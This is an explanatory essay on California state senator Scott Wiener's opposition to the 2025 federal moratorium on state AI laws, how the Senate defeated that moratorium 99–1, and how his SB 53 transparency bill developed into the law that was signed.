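# Scott Wiener's statements against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

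## What would the moratorium have done, and how was it defeated?

The federal moratorium on state AI laws was a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, congressional Republicans' 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May, Senate Republicans rewrote it several times in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

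Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was one of the moratorium's opponents. He wrote SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only AI systems costing more than $100 million to train. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, the bill would mainly have required developers to test their models for the ability to cause critical harm and to put guardrails in place against that risk. It would also have protected whistleblowers at the leading laboratories and created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener had a second AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature when the moratorium came up in Congress the following spring. By May 16, MarketBeat was quoting his criticism of the federal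 plan.

The moratorium relied on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress may also explicitly forbid the states to regulate a subject, which is called express preemption. The moratorium was an example of express preemption, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They write that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, and that the moratorium's supporters feared a patchwork of differing rules that would burden small companies most.

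An ordinary bill would have had little chance in the Senate, where it usually takes 60 votes to end debate and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on spending, revenue and debt, limits debate and lets a simple majority pass the bill. But the Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" provisions out of these bills, such as those that change neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, gives an opinion on each challenge, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision that fails. Republicans would then have needed at least seven Democrats to keep the moratorium, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington.

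### The House text

Section 43201 of the House bill contained both the moratorium and $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the wording that the House passed. For ten years from enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof" (such as a county or city) "may enforce" any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Because the ban applied only to enforcement, legislatures could have kept passing AI bills, but nobody could have enforced them until 2035 unless an exception applied.

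The ban's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system did not have to involve AI, so an insurer's risk score based on ordinary statistics would count. The term included any computational process built on statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, recommendation or similar output that materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

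Under the exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits, zoning and procurement to speed its adoption. States could apply substantive requirements to AI, meaning rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees, only if federal law imposed them too, or if a generally applicable law imposed them in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, cost-based and the same for AI and non-AI systems. A general ban on deceptive business practices would therefore have survived, but a duty to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, like the one in SB 1047, would not have.

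It was uncertain how much else would have survived, partly because of the drafting. The text used "and" to join its conditions about a law's purpose, substance and fees, so a literal reading would have protected only laws that met all of them, including the condition that the law exist mainly to facilitate AI. Frazier and Thierer read the conditions as separate exceptions, which makes better sense of the reference to generally applicable laws. In their view, a broad privacy statute such as the California Consumer Privacy Act would generally have survived, but an amendment requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI could have been blocked. They added that courts might have resolved doubts in the states' favor, under a presumption that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to.

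Shortly before the floor vote, House Republicans added an exemption for any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the change came after talks with consumer protection groups and was important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The exemption did little to help states that enforce their AI rules through civil penalties.

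The House Energy and Commerce Committee sent the moratorium to the House floor by a vote of 29–24. Some sources give 30–24, which was the vote on a different subtitle of the committee's share of the budget bill. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records 29–24 for Subtitle C, on communications, and 30–24 for Subtitle D, on health. The table of contents in the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* places the moratorium, Section 43201, in Subtitle C. The committee also rejected an amendment by its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the moratorium. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also failed to remove it in the Rules Committee, and on May 22 the House passed the bill 215–214.

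California had more to lose than most states. The Markup, now part of CalMatters, counted 20 existing California AI laws that the moratorium would have threatened, and another 30 proposals before the legislature. It also cited a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that about 43 states had enacted since 2016. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the head of its privacy agency publicly opposed the measure.

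### From a ban to a condition on funding

The House text was highly vulnerable to a challenge under the Byrd rule. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried in committee to give it a budgetary purpose, arguing that Congress needed the moratorium to "safeguard" the $500 million for federal computers. The connection was weak, because the Commerce Department can install AI in its own offices regardless of what California requires of AI companies.

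On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, released text that dropped the outright ban, as Roll Call (2025) reported, and put $500 million for AI infrastructure into an existing federal broadband grant program. To be eligible, a state would have to pause its AI regulation. The program, called Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), already had $42.45 billion to distribute. Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz bill* described the change as a possible way around the Byrd rule, since a grant condition determines who may receive federal money, while a ban affects the federal budget only remotely. States could formally refuse the condition, though a state that had counted on the money for rural internet lines might not have felt free to do so.

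The maneuver worked, and on June 21 the parliamentarian found that the provision could stay in the bill, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Cruz published another revision on June 25, which called the moratorium a "temporary pause", and two days later the parliamentarian also cleared a narrower version, News From The States reported.

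By then the argument had shifted to how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said it would risk only a share of the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the program "optional" and said participating states could keep their technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the entire $42.45 billion was at stake.

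In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell described how the bill tied existing broadband money to the moratorium. The federal government had already committed the money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. The new text barred them from doing so until they certified that they were complying with the moratorium. It restricted funds under "this section", which Cantwell read as the whole broadband statute. The agency in charge could also take back money from a state that did not comply, and the AI condition would apply when the agency paid that money out again. Utah, for example, had an allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Cantwell concluded that the $317 million would be frozen even if Utah never sought money from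 the new fund.

Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) had already reported that the June 5 text included the power to take money back that Cantwell described. She and Cruz never agreed on whether the text, as revised later in June, still applied that power to the old money, and the provision was defeated before any court could decide. Insurance Journal (2025) accepted Cruz's account and described the revised version as a limit on the new fund alone. The uncertainty was enough to give a governor with broadband contracts waiting a reason to object.

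### The compromise and the vote

With the procedural obstacle gone, the provision still needed Republican votes, and several Republicans, most prominently Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, were unhappy with it. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to block it. On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states would still have to accept it to get access to the $500 million. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists the new exemptions: state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights (a person's rights over the use of their name, image and voice).

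These exemptions protected a law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published the same evening, that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the deal. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI and its costs fall almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to sue over the phrase, since any firm facing enforcement could probably go to court to block it. The R Street Institute, in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, took the friendlier view that the deal simply named a few kinds of general law that the moratorium would have spared anyway. That may be a fair account of the intention, but it does not resolve the problem with the ELVIS Act,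 which is not a general law in any ordinary sense.

The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported quick pushback, much of it against the burden clause, and Blackburn withdrew on Monday. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a statement in which Blackburn called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the provision altogether. Its full text is "Strike section 40012." Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them as sponsors.

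According to the privacy group EPIC in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the Senate reached the amendment to remove the moratorium at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on the budget bill. The amendment passed 99–1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes his explanation that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" and his complaint that "outside interests" had opposed a deal President Trump supported. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* names some of the opponents he blamed, including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader, and notes that he left out the many Republican officials on the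 same side. According to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, the opposition included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states.

The balance of votes in the Senate explains the lopsided result better than a sudden change of heart does. Democrats held 47 seats and were united against the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn had left the deal, its supporters had no prospect of winning, and voting to keep the moratorium would have put them on record against their own governors without changing the outcome. Some Republicans did object on the merits. Axios (2025) mentions senators who valued their own states' AI laws and others who disliked the threat to internet grants. But the 99 senators who voted to remove the provision did not all oppose preemption. Blackburn herself wanted states to keep their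 powers only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

The Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium later that day, 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose committee had first approved the moratorium, promised to keep working for it, saying "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

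## What did Wiener say against it, and do the arguments hold?

Wiener's main objection was that Congress had failed to regulate AI and now wanted to stop the states from doing so. He also thought the ban was far too broad, and he responded to companies that feared a patchwork of state laws. The record largely supports him on congressional inaction, though he overstated it. He was right about the ban's breadth for some civil laws but wrong for criminal ones.

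### The statements on record

Wiener responded to the House text on social media, calling the proposal "truly gross". He wrote that Congress was incapable of meaningful AI regulation but "quite capable of failing to act while also banning states from acting". Brown and O'Brien (2025) quote him in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, an Associated Press story of May 16.

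On May 20, he and 34 other California legislators from both parties signed a letter to the leaders of the U.S. House of Representatives. The signatories called the moratorium "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". The California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* misspells his name as "Weiner" in its list of signatories.

A larger letter followed, from 260 state lawmakers in all 50 states. Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* dates it to June 3. The organizers' announcement, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, names only the two lead signatories, Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. There is no evidence that Wiener signed the letter, so its arguments cannot be attributed to him.

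Wiener also does not appear in two California reports on the July 1 Senate vote. The Markup quoted his colleague Josh Becker, and San José Spotlight's *California lawmakers celebrate AI moratorium stripped from bill* quoted Becker, Aisha Wahab and Tom Umberg. Wiener gave his fullest response in a speech in Sacramento on July 8. In Capitol Weekly's transcript, *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025), he calls the moratorium "one of the most irresponsible things I've seen in a long time" and its defeat "a huge win".

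### Congressional inaction

In the July speech, Wiener said Congress had passed no law on data privacy, social media, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike) or deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). He said it had done "literally nothing" on AI.

The numbers mostly support him. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that members of Congress proposed more than 220 AI bills in 2024 and passed four. It also says states passed more than 130 AI laws that year, whereas the outlet's July report gave 131 as the total since 2016. Either way, the states passed more than Congress did in 2024, because California alone passed 22. Marsha Blackburn drew the same conclusion about Congress on the Senate floor, saying, "This body has proven that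 it cannot legislate on emerging technology," according to San José Spotlight.

But "literally nothing" was wrong. In May, Brown and O'Brien had reported that President Trump was about to sign the Take It Down Act, a bipartisan bill on distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. He signed it seven weeks before Wiener told his audience that there was no federal deepfake law. Wiener also said that no federal law prohibited creating deepfake pornography of a 14-year-old girl. The new act deals with publishing such images, not creating them, but the federal child pornography statute already covered images altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct.

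Wiener put it more carefully in an October 2025 interview with the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. He granted that Congress has "done some things" but said it had passed no significant technology regulation since about the 1990s, even when Democrats were in charge (transcript in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reports that at a Washington conference on February 9, 2026, he cited the lack of federal laws on privacy, net neutrality and children's use of social media. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also quotes him calling it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do the same. By then he was running for Congress, and his platform, *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), returned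 to the stronger claim that Congress "has done absolutely nothing" to govern AI.

The reasons for Congress's inaction complicate Wiener's case. Disagreement over preemption has itself doomed recent federal privacy bills, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A supporter of the moratorium could therefore reply that states, by defending their own laws, help cause the inaction they cite as their reason for acting. Wiener blames the industry. In an August 2024 interview quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, he said that the companies telling states to leave regulation to Congress "are the same corporate actors that are making it impossible for Congress". His example was net neutrality. Telecom and cable companies defeated a federal effort, and California then passed its own law in 2018. By September 2025 he was also describing federal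 attempts to block state AI laws as Trump "rewarding his funders", as quoted in Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025). Even if that were Trump's motive, it would not make the moratorium bad policy.

The moratorium did not require Congress to pass AI legislation of its own. In the July speech Wiener said that Congress normally passes comprehensive legislation and then keeps the states from undermining it. Jay Obernolte, later one of the moratorium's main defenders in the House, had raised the same problem at a conference in February 2025, where, according to Obsolete, he said, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought the moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds".

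Obsolete goes further and describes preemption without a federal replacement as something Congress "has never really done before". That is too strong, because a 1994 law stopped states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services, largely to deregulate the business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. But both were much narrower than a ban on AI regulation, and Wiener claimed only that Congress does not "normally" act this way.

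The May 20 letter made the same complaint on constitutional grounds. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate private conduct but may not give orders to state legislatures. The signatories argued that the moratorium had the same defect. The comparison is weaker than they suggested. The Court also explained in *Murphy* that a provision worded as a command to the states can be valid preemption if its effect is to give private parties a right to act free of state rules, as airline deregulation did. A court could have read the House text as giving AI companies such a right. *Murphy* became even less relevant once the Senate replaced the ban with a funding condition.

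Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, offered a better defense of a pause, because it does not depend on Congress acting soon. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng (2025) argued that rules written early tend to be bad. While a technology is new, companies can exaggerate its benefits and dangers with little challenge from the press. Some use the resulting fear to win regulations that burden their competitors, especially developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Regulators later learn more and relax the rules, as Ng thinks the European Union did with its AI Act. A moratorium would give regulators time to learn before they write rules. He gave SB 1047 as one example of a bad early rule, comparing it to holding a hammer's maker liable for what a buyer does with it.

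Wiener did not mention Ng in his July speech, but part of it can be read as a reply. He said governments have a long history of ignoring technology's risks and acting only when "the horse is out of the barn", as with social media. He also denied that SB 1047 was a step with unknown consequences, since the large AI companies had already publicly promised to do the safety evaluations it would have required.

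Ng's examples do not clearly favor a federal ban either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators cut back their own AI bill before their governor signed it, so both states corrected the problem without Congress. New York's legislature did pass a safety bill that Ng disliked, which was awaiting the governor's decision when he wrote. But Ng supported bans on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and conceded that a ten-year blanket moratorium was perhaps "a step too far". He suggested a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic proposals, which is a serious alternative, but the House had passed the ten-year blanket version.

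### The breadth of the ban

In the May 20 letter, the signatories criticized the bill's definition of AI, which included any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". They compared the term to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. They said the definition included spell-checkers, spam filters and robot vacuums as well as facial recognition and chatbots that pose as doctors. They were right about the definition, but they also claimed that the moratorium would "wipe out" all state efforts of this kind, which ignored the exceptions.

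Laws against sexual deepfakes are a fair test of the complaint because Wiener cited them. In July 2025 he said the ban would have stopped states from regulating AI "whether around kiddie porn or nuclear weapons or anything else". Route Fifty reported that in February 2026 he called the federal effort "ham-handed" and said it would have preempted laws on deepfake revenge porn, although he doubted that this was the intent.

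The bill had no exemption for criminal laws when Wiener signed the May 20 letter, but the version the House passed two days later had one. That exemption would have protected California's AB 1831. Its author says in the California State Assembly's *Leading Common Sense AI Safety* that AB 1831 makes it illegal to create, possess or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Wiener's July statement about child pornography was therefore wrong about criminal laws under the bill the House passed.

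Civil laws, which let victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor, had no such exemption. How they would have fared depends on how the states wrote them:

- California's AB 602, from 2019, lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. It applies to digital alteration of any kind, so it had a good claim to the exception for generally applicable laws, if it counted as regulating AI at all.
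- A law that gave victims a right to sue only over AI-generated images would probably have fallen, and so would a duty on the makers of AI image generators to block such pictures.
- Where one law contained both criminal penalties and a right to sue, the exemption would have covered it only "to the extent that" it was criminal. Prosecutors could have gone on using it, while victims' lawsuits would have needed another exception.

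Even laws with a good claim to an exception faced some risk. Amba Kak, codirector of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization, thought it reasonable to read the House text as sparing state privacy laws, but told The Markup that nobody could count on courts to agree. Civil deepfake laws faced the same uncertainty. The Senate compromise of June 29 exempted criminal and noncriminal laws on child sexual abuse material, but only if they passed its burden test.

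States were still adding to these laws when the Senate voted. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports new sexual deepfake laws in Rhode Island and Connecticut in its bulletin for that week. If Wiener's 2026 remark about revenge porn laws refers to civil laws aimed at AI, it is therefore easier to defend than his 2025 remark about child pornography.

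Congress could also meet the complaint about breadth by writing a narrower ban, but this would do little to help Wiener, whose own bills regulate the companies that develop the largest models. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft in June 2026. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office.

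### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Obernolte told the House committee that a patchwork was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", The Markup reported. He said it would most harm entrepreneurs who could not afford to follow different rules in different states, and he worried that the rules would change completely every few years as the politics changed. He also denied that the moratorium was a gift to the largest companies, IAPP reported. This is the most persuasive part of his case, since a large company can pay lawyers to track every state's laws and a startup usually cannot.

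The letter Wiener signed acknowledged "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'", and in July he said that he would prefer federal regulation. But he said to anyone who expected Congress to provide it, "I have a bridge to sell you". Until it did, California could write a law that served as a template for other states. Six attorneys general, including California's, had made a related point in a June 23 letter, summarized in Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). They called concern about a patchwork overstated because states regularly build on one another's laws.

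There is little evidence that state AI laws contradict one another. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for a case where one state required what another prohibited. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of incompatible duties. Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data that Californians may ask them to delete, but California's law makes an exception for data that other laws require companies to keep. Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, add that many state laws overlap, which could make them easier to follow. They asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple about the burden of state laws and got no answers.

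Even compatible laws can be expensive to comply with. When they use dozens of definitions, a company has to keep working out whether each law applies to it, and that costs a small firm proportionately more. Wiener's own SB 1047 was a poor example of this burden because of its high cost threshold. Obernolte's argument has more force against laws on the use of AI in hiring or housing, which can reach much smaller businesses. Obsolete points out that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States and has still narrowed the gap. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation as such would lose the race, but a weaker one to Obernolte, who complained about many different sets of rules.

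A company may also deal with a patchwork of state laws by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, and then that state makes policy for the whole country. Rozenshtein, who raised this with Wiener in the *Scaling Laws* interview, was happy for states to regulate data centers or the use of AI in hiring and renting. But he said the way a company builds its most advanced models affects people in Minnesota as much as in California, and he asked whether such questions should be left to Congress. Frazier asked how Wiener could welcome the national effects of California's AI laws while objecting when other states tried to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders.

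Wiener told Frazier that there was a great difference between imprisoning someone in another state for helping with an abortion and setting rules for companies that choose to do business in California. That is a reasonable account of what a state may do, but Rozenshtein had already accepted that California was within its legal rights and was asking who ought to decide. Wiener replied that in an ideal world a functional federal government would, but that he was "not holding my breath".

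## How did Wiener tie the fight to SB 53?

Wiener's office said SB 53 built on the Senate's vote against the moratorium, and a week later Wiener cited the moratorium as a reason for California to act. Neither said the vote had caused him to expand the bill. He credited the expansion to a working group of experts that Newsom had convened, and the dates are consistent with his account. But the vote still mattered to SB 53, because the moratorium would have made most of what he added in July unenforceable.

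### The bill before and after the vote

While Congress debated the moratorium, SB 53 was a modest bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, describes protections for whistleblowers who report "critical risks" from AI models. The bill also required developers to give workers an anonymous way to report these risks. The rest of it created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener had first proposed in SB 1047. Training AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told legislators that Stanford had only 300 such chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. CalCompute had no money yet, and the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) made it depend on a later appropriation.

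The state senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28, six days after the U.S. House passed the moratorium, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). On July 1, a few hours after the U.S. Senate removed the moratorium, the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 53 12–0. The committee's *Agenda* (2025) still listed the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers".

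A week later it was a much bigger bill. Wiener's amendments entered the text on July 8, and he announced them the next day. They applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the new duties:

- A developer had to publish and carry out a safety and security protocol. It had to explain how the company tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them, whether it used outside assessors, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk was one of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
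- With each new model, the developer had to publish a transparency report containing the results of its risk assessments. If releasing the model posed a catastrophic risk, the company had to explain why it was releasing it anyway.
- The developer had to report critical safety incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days. These included the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior.

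The bill did not set a required level of safety for models. It also created no new liability for harm that a model causes. Wiener stressed this point on social media, and MultiState reported that he ended one message with "No liability."

### What Wiener and his allies said about the vote

Wiener's July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, mentions the 99–1 vote and adds, "By boosting transparency, SB 53 builds on this vote for accountability." His office wrote that sentence, and Wiener's own quoted statement in the release does not mention the vote. It describes SB 53 as "building on the Working Group Report's recommendations".

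The release describes the vote imprecisely. It dates the vote to "weeks ago", though only eight days had passed. It also says the provision would have prevented states from "enacting" AI regulations, but the House text barred only enforcement, and the version the Senate removed was a condition on federal money. California could have passed SB 53 under either one. The phrase "vote for accountability" is not quite accurate either, since the vote required nothing of AI companies and some of the senators who voted to remove the moratorium, including Cruz, had wanted it. SB 53 built on the vote only in that it used a power the vote had left with the states.

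Wiener made the connection himself on July 16, at a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that the committee had been given about a week to digest the amendments. Wiener replied that the matter was urgent. He repeated his complaint about Congress's inaction and said that industry figures had helped to push a moratorium "that was fortunately killed". He concluded that it was "all the more important for California to act". Wiener treated the moratorium as further evidence that California could not rely on Congress, whereas his office's press release treated the Senate's vote as support for SB 53.

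The bill's sponsors also made the link. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, noted in its own July 9 release that the amendments followed the moratorium's defeat. The group had organized five open letters against the moratorium and was co-sponsoring SB 53. In the same release, Olle said California should act "on the heels of the defeat" of the moratorium, given federal inaction. By September, Wiener's office had dropped the theme from its publicity. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, released after the bill passed, reuses long stretches of the July text but leaves out the paragraph on the Senate vote.

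### How the moratorium would have applied

If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced all of the July bill.

The moratorium would almost certainly have made SB 53's duties to publish safety protocols and transparency reports unenforceable. Its exceptions for substantive rules would not have covered them, because they were documentation requirements that applied only to AI developers and that no federal law imposed. The exemption for criminal penalties would not have helped, because the attorney general could seek only civil penalties. California might have saved one small part of the bill, the requirement that companies publish assessments of the risks from models they used internally. The moratorium covered only models "entered into interstate commerce", and the state could have argued that an unreleased model did not qualify. But a company that used the model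 to write software for customers across the country would have had a good counterargument.

The moratorium would have blocked the 15-day deadline for incident reports for the same reasons. But the attorney general could probably still have set up the reporting system, since receiving reports is not enforcement. Companies could have used it voluntarily, as could members of the public, whom the bill also invited to report incidents.

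Lawyers could have argued either way about whether the moratorium blocked SB 53's whistleblower protections. In California's favor, the protections govern how an employer treats its workers rather than how it designs or sells a model. Employment is also a traditional subject of state law, so the presumption against displacing state powers would have favored California. But the protections applied only to AI developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups later complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company challenging the law could have made the same argument. California's general whistleblower statute would have survived the moratorium, but it protects people who report violations of law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, pointed out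 that much of the danger SB 53 addressed was not illegal.

The moratorium would not have blocked CalCompute, because a state that plans a computing cluster for its own university system is not regulating anyone's AI. Even if a court had disagreed, the House text exempted laws that mainly help people adopt AI. CalCompute had no appropriation, which was a bigger threat to it than Congress was.

### Did the vote cause the expansion?

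The moratorium therefore threatened the July additions far more than the bill as it stood in June, so Wiener had a reason to wait for the Senate to act before adding them. No public document shows that he waited for that reason, and the working group's schedule explains the timing at least as well.

Newsom convened the group in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed that bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report drew on case studies to propose principles for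 "evidence-based" legislation. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency from developers, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. MultiState thought the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, and noted that the draft's principles closely resembled SB 1047.

Wiener told the July 16 hearing he had made clear earlier in the year that he was waiting for the report. Irwin, though unhappy with the result, accepted this: "I know you were waiting for the report to come out." The calendar also left him little time. The Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) lists the summer recess as July 19 to August 17, and the session was due to end on September 12. If Wiener had waited much longer, he would have had to make the changes after the privacy committee's hearing, in the last four weeks of the session.

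Wiener could have moved sooner, since the Judiciary Committee did not hear the bill until two weeks after the report came out. He may have been waiting for the Senate, or his office may have spent the two weeks drafting. He said his office had released an outline of its plans "very quickly after the report came out", but he did not give the date. An outline from June would show that he intended to expand the bill while the moratorium was still pending, but not whether he would have gone ahead if the Senate had kept the moratorium.

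### From the July bill to the signed law

The privacy committee made the bill stricter before approving it 9–0. Its amendments required annual independent audits from 2030 and a report to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat. They also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

With the moratorium gone, companies made the patchwork argument in California. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that they complained, mostly in private, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On August 11, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic also preferred federal rules to a patchwork but endorsed SB 53 because AI progress "won't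 wait for consensus in Washington".

Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in late August. Two rounds of amendments substantially changed the bill over the next ten days.

| | Before the late amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
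| Smaller developers of equally large models | No duty to publish | A simpler transparency report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to injury or death |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protections | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
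| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Most of these changes favored the companies, but the lower casualty figure and the new duty on smaller developers did not. The amendments also barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so Wiener accepted preemption of local rules, but in a bill that set statewide rules instead.

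The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29–8. Newsom signed it on September 29. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

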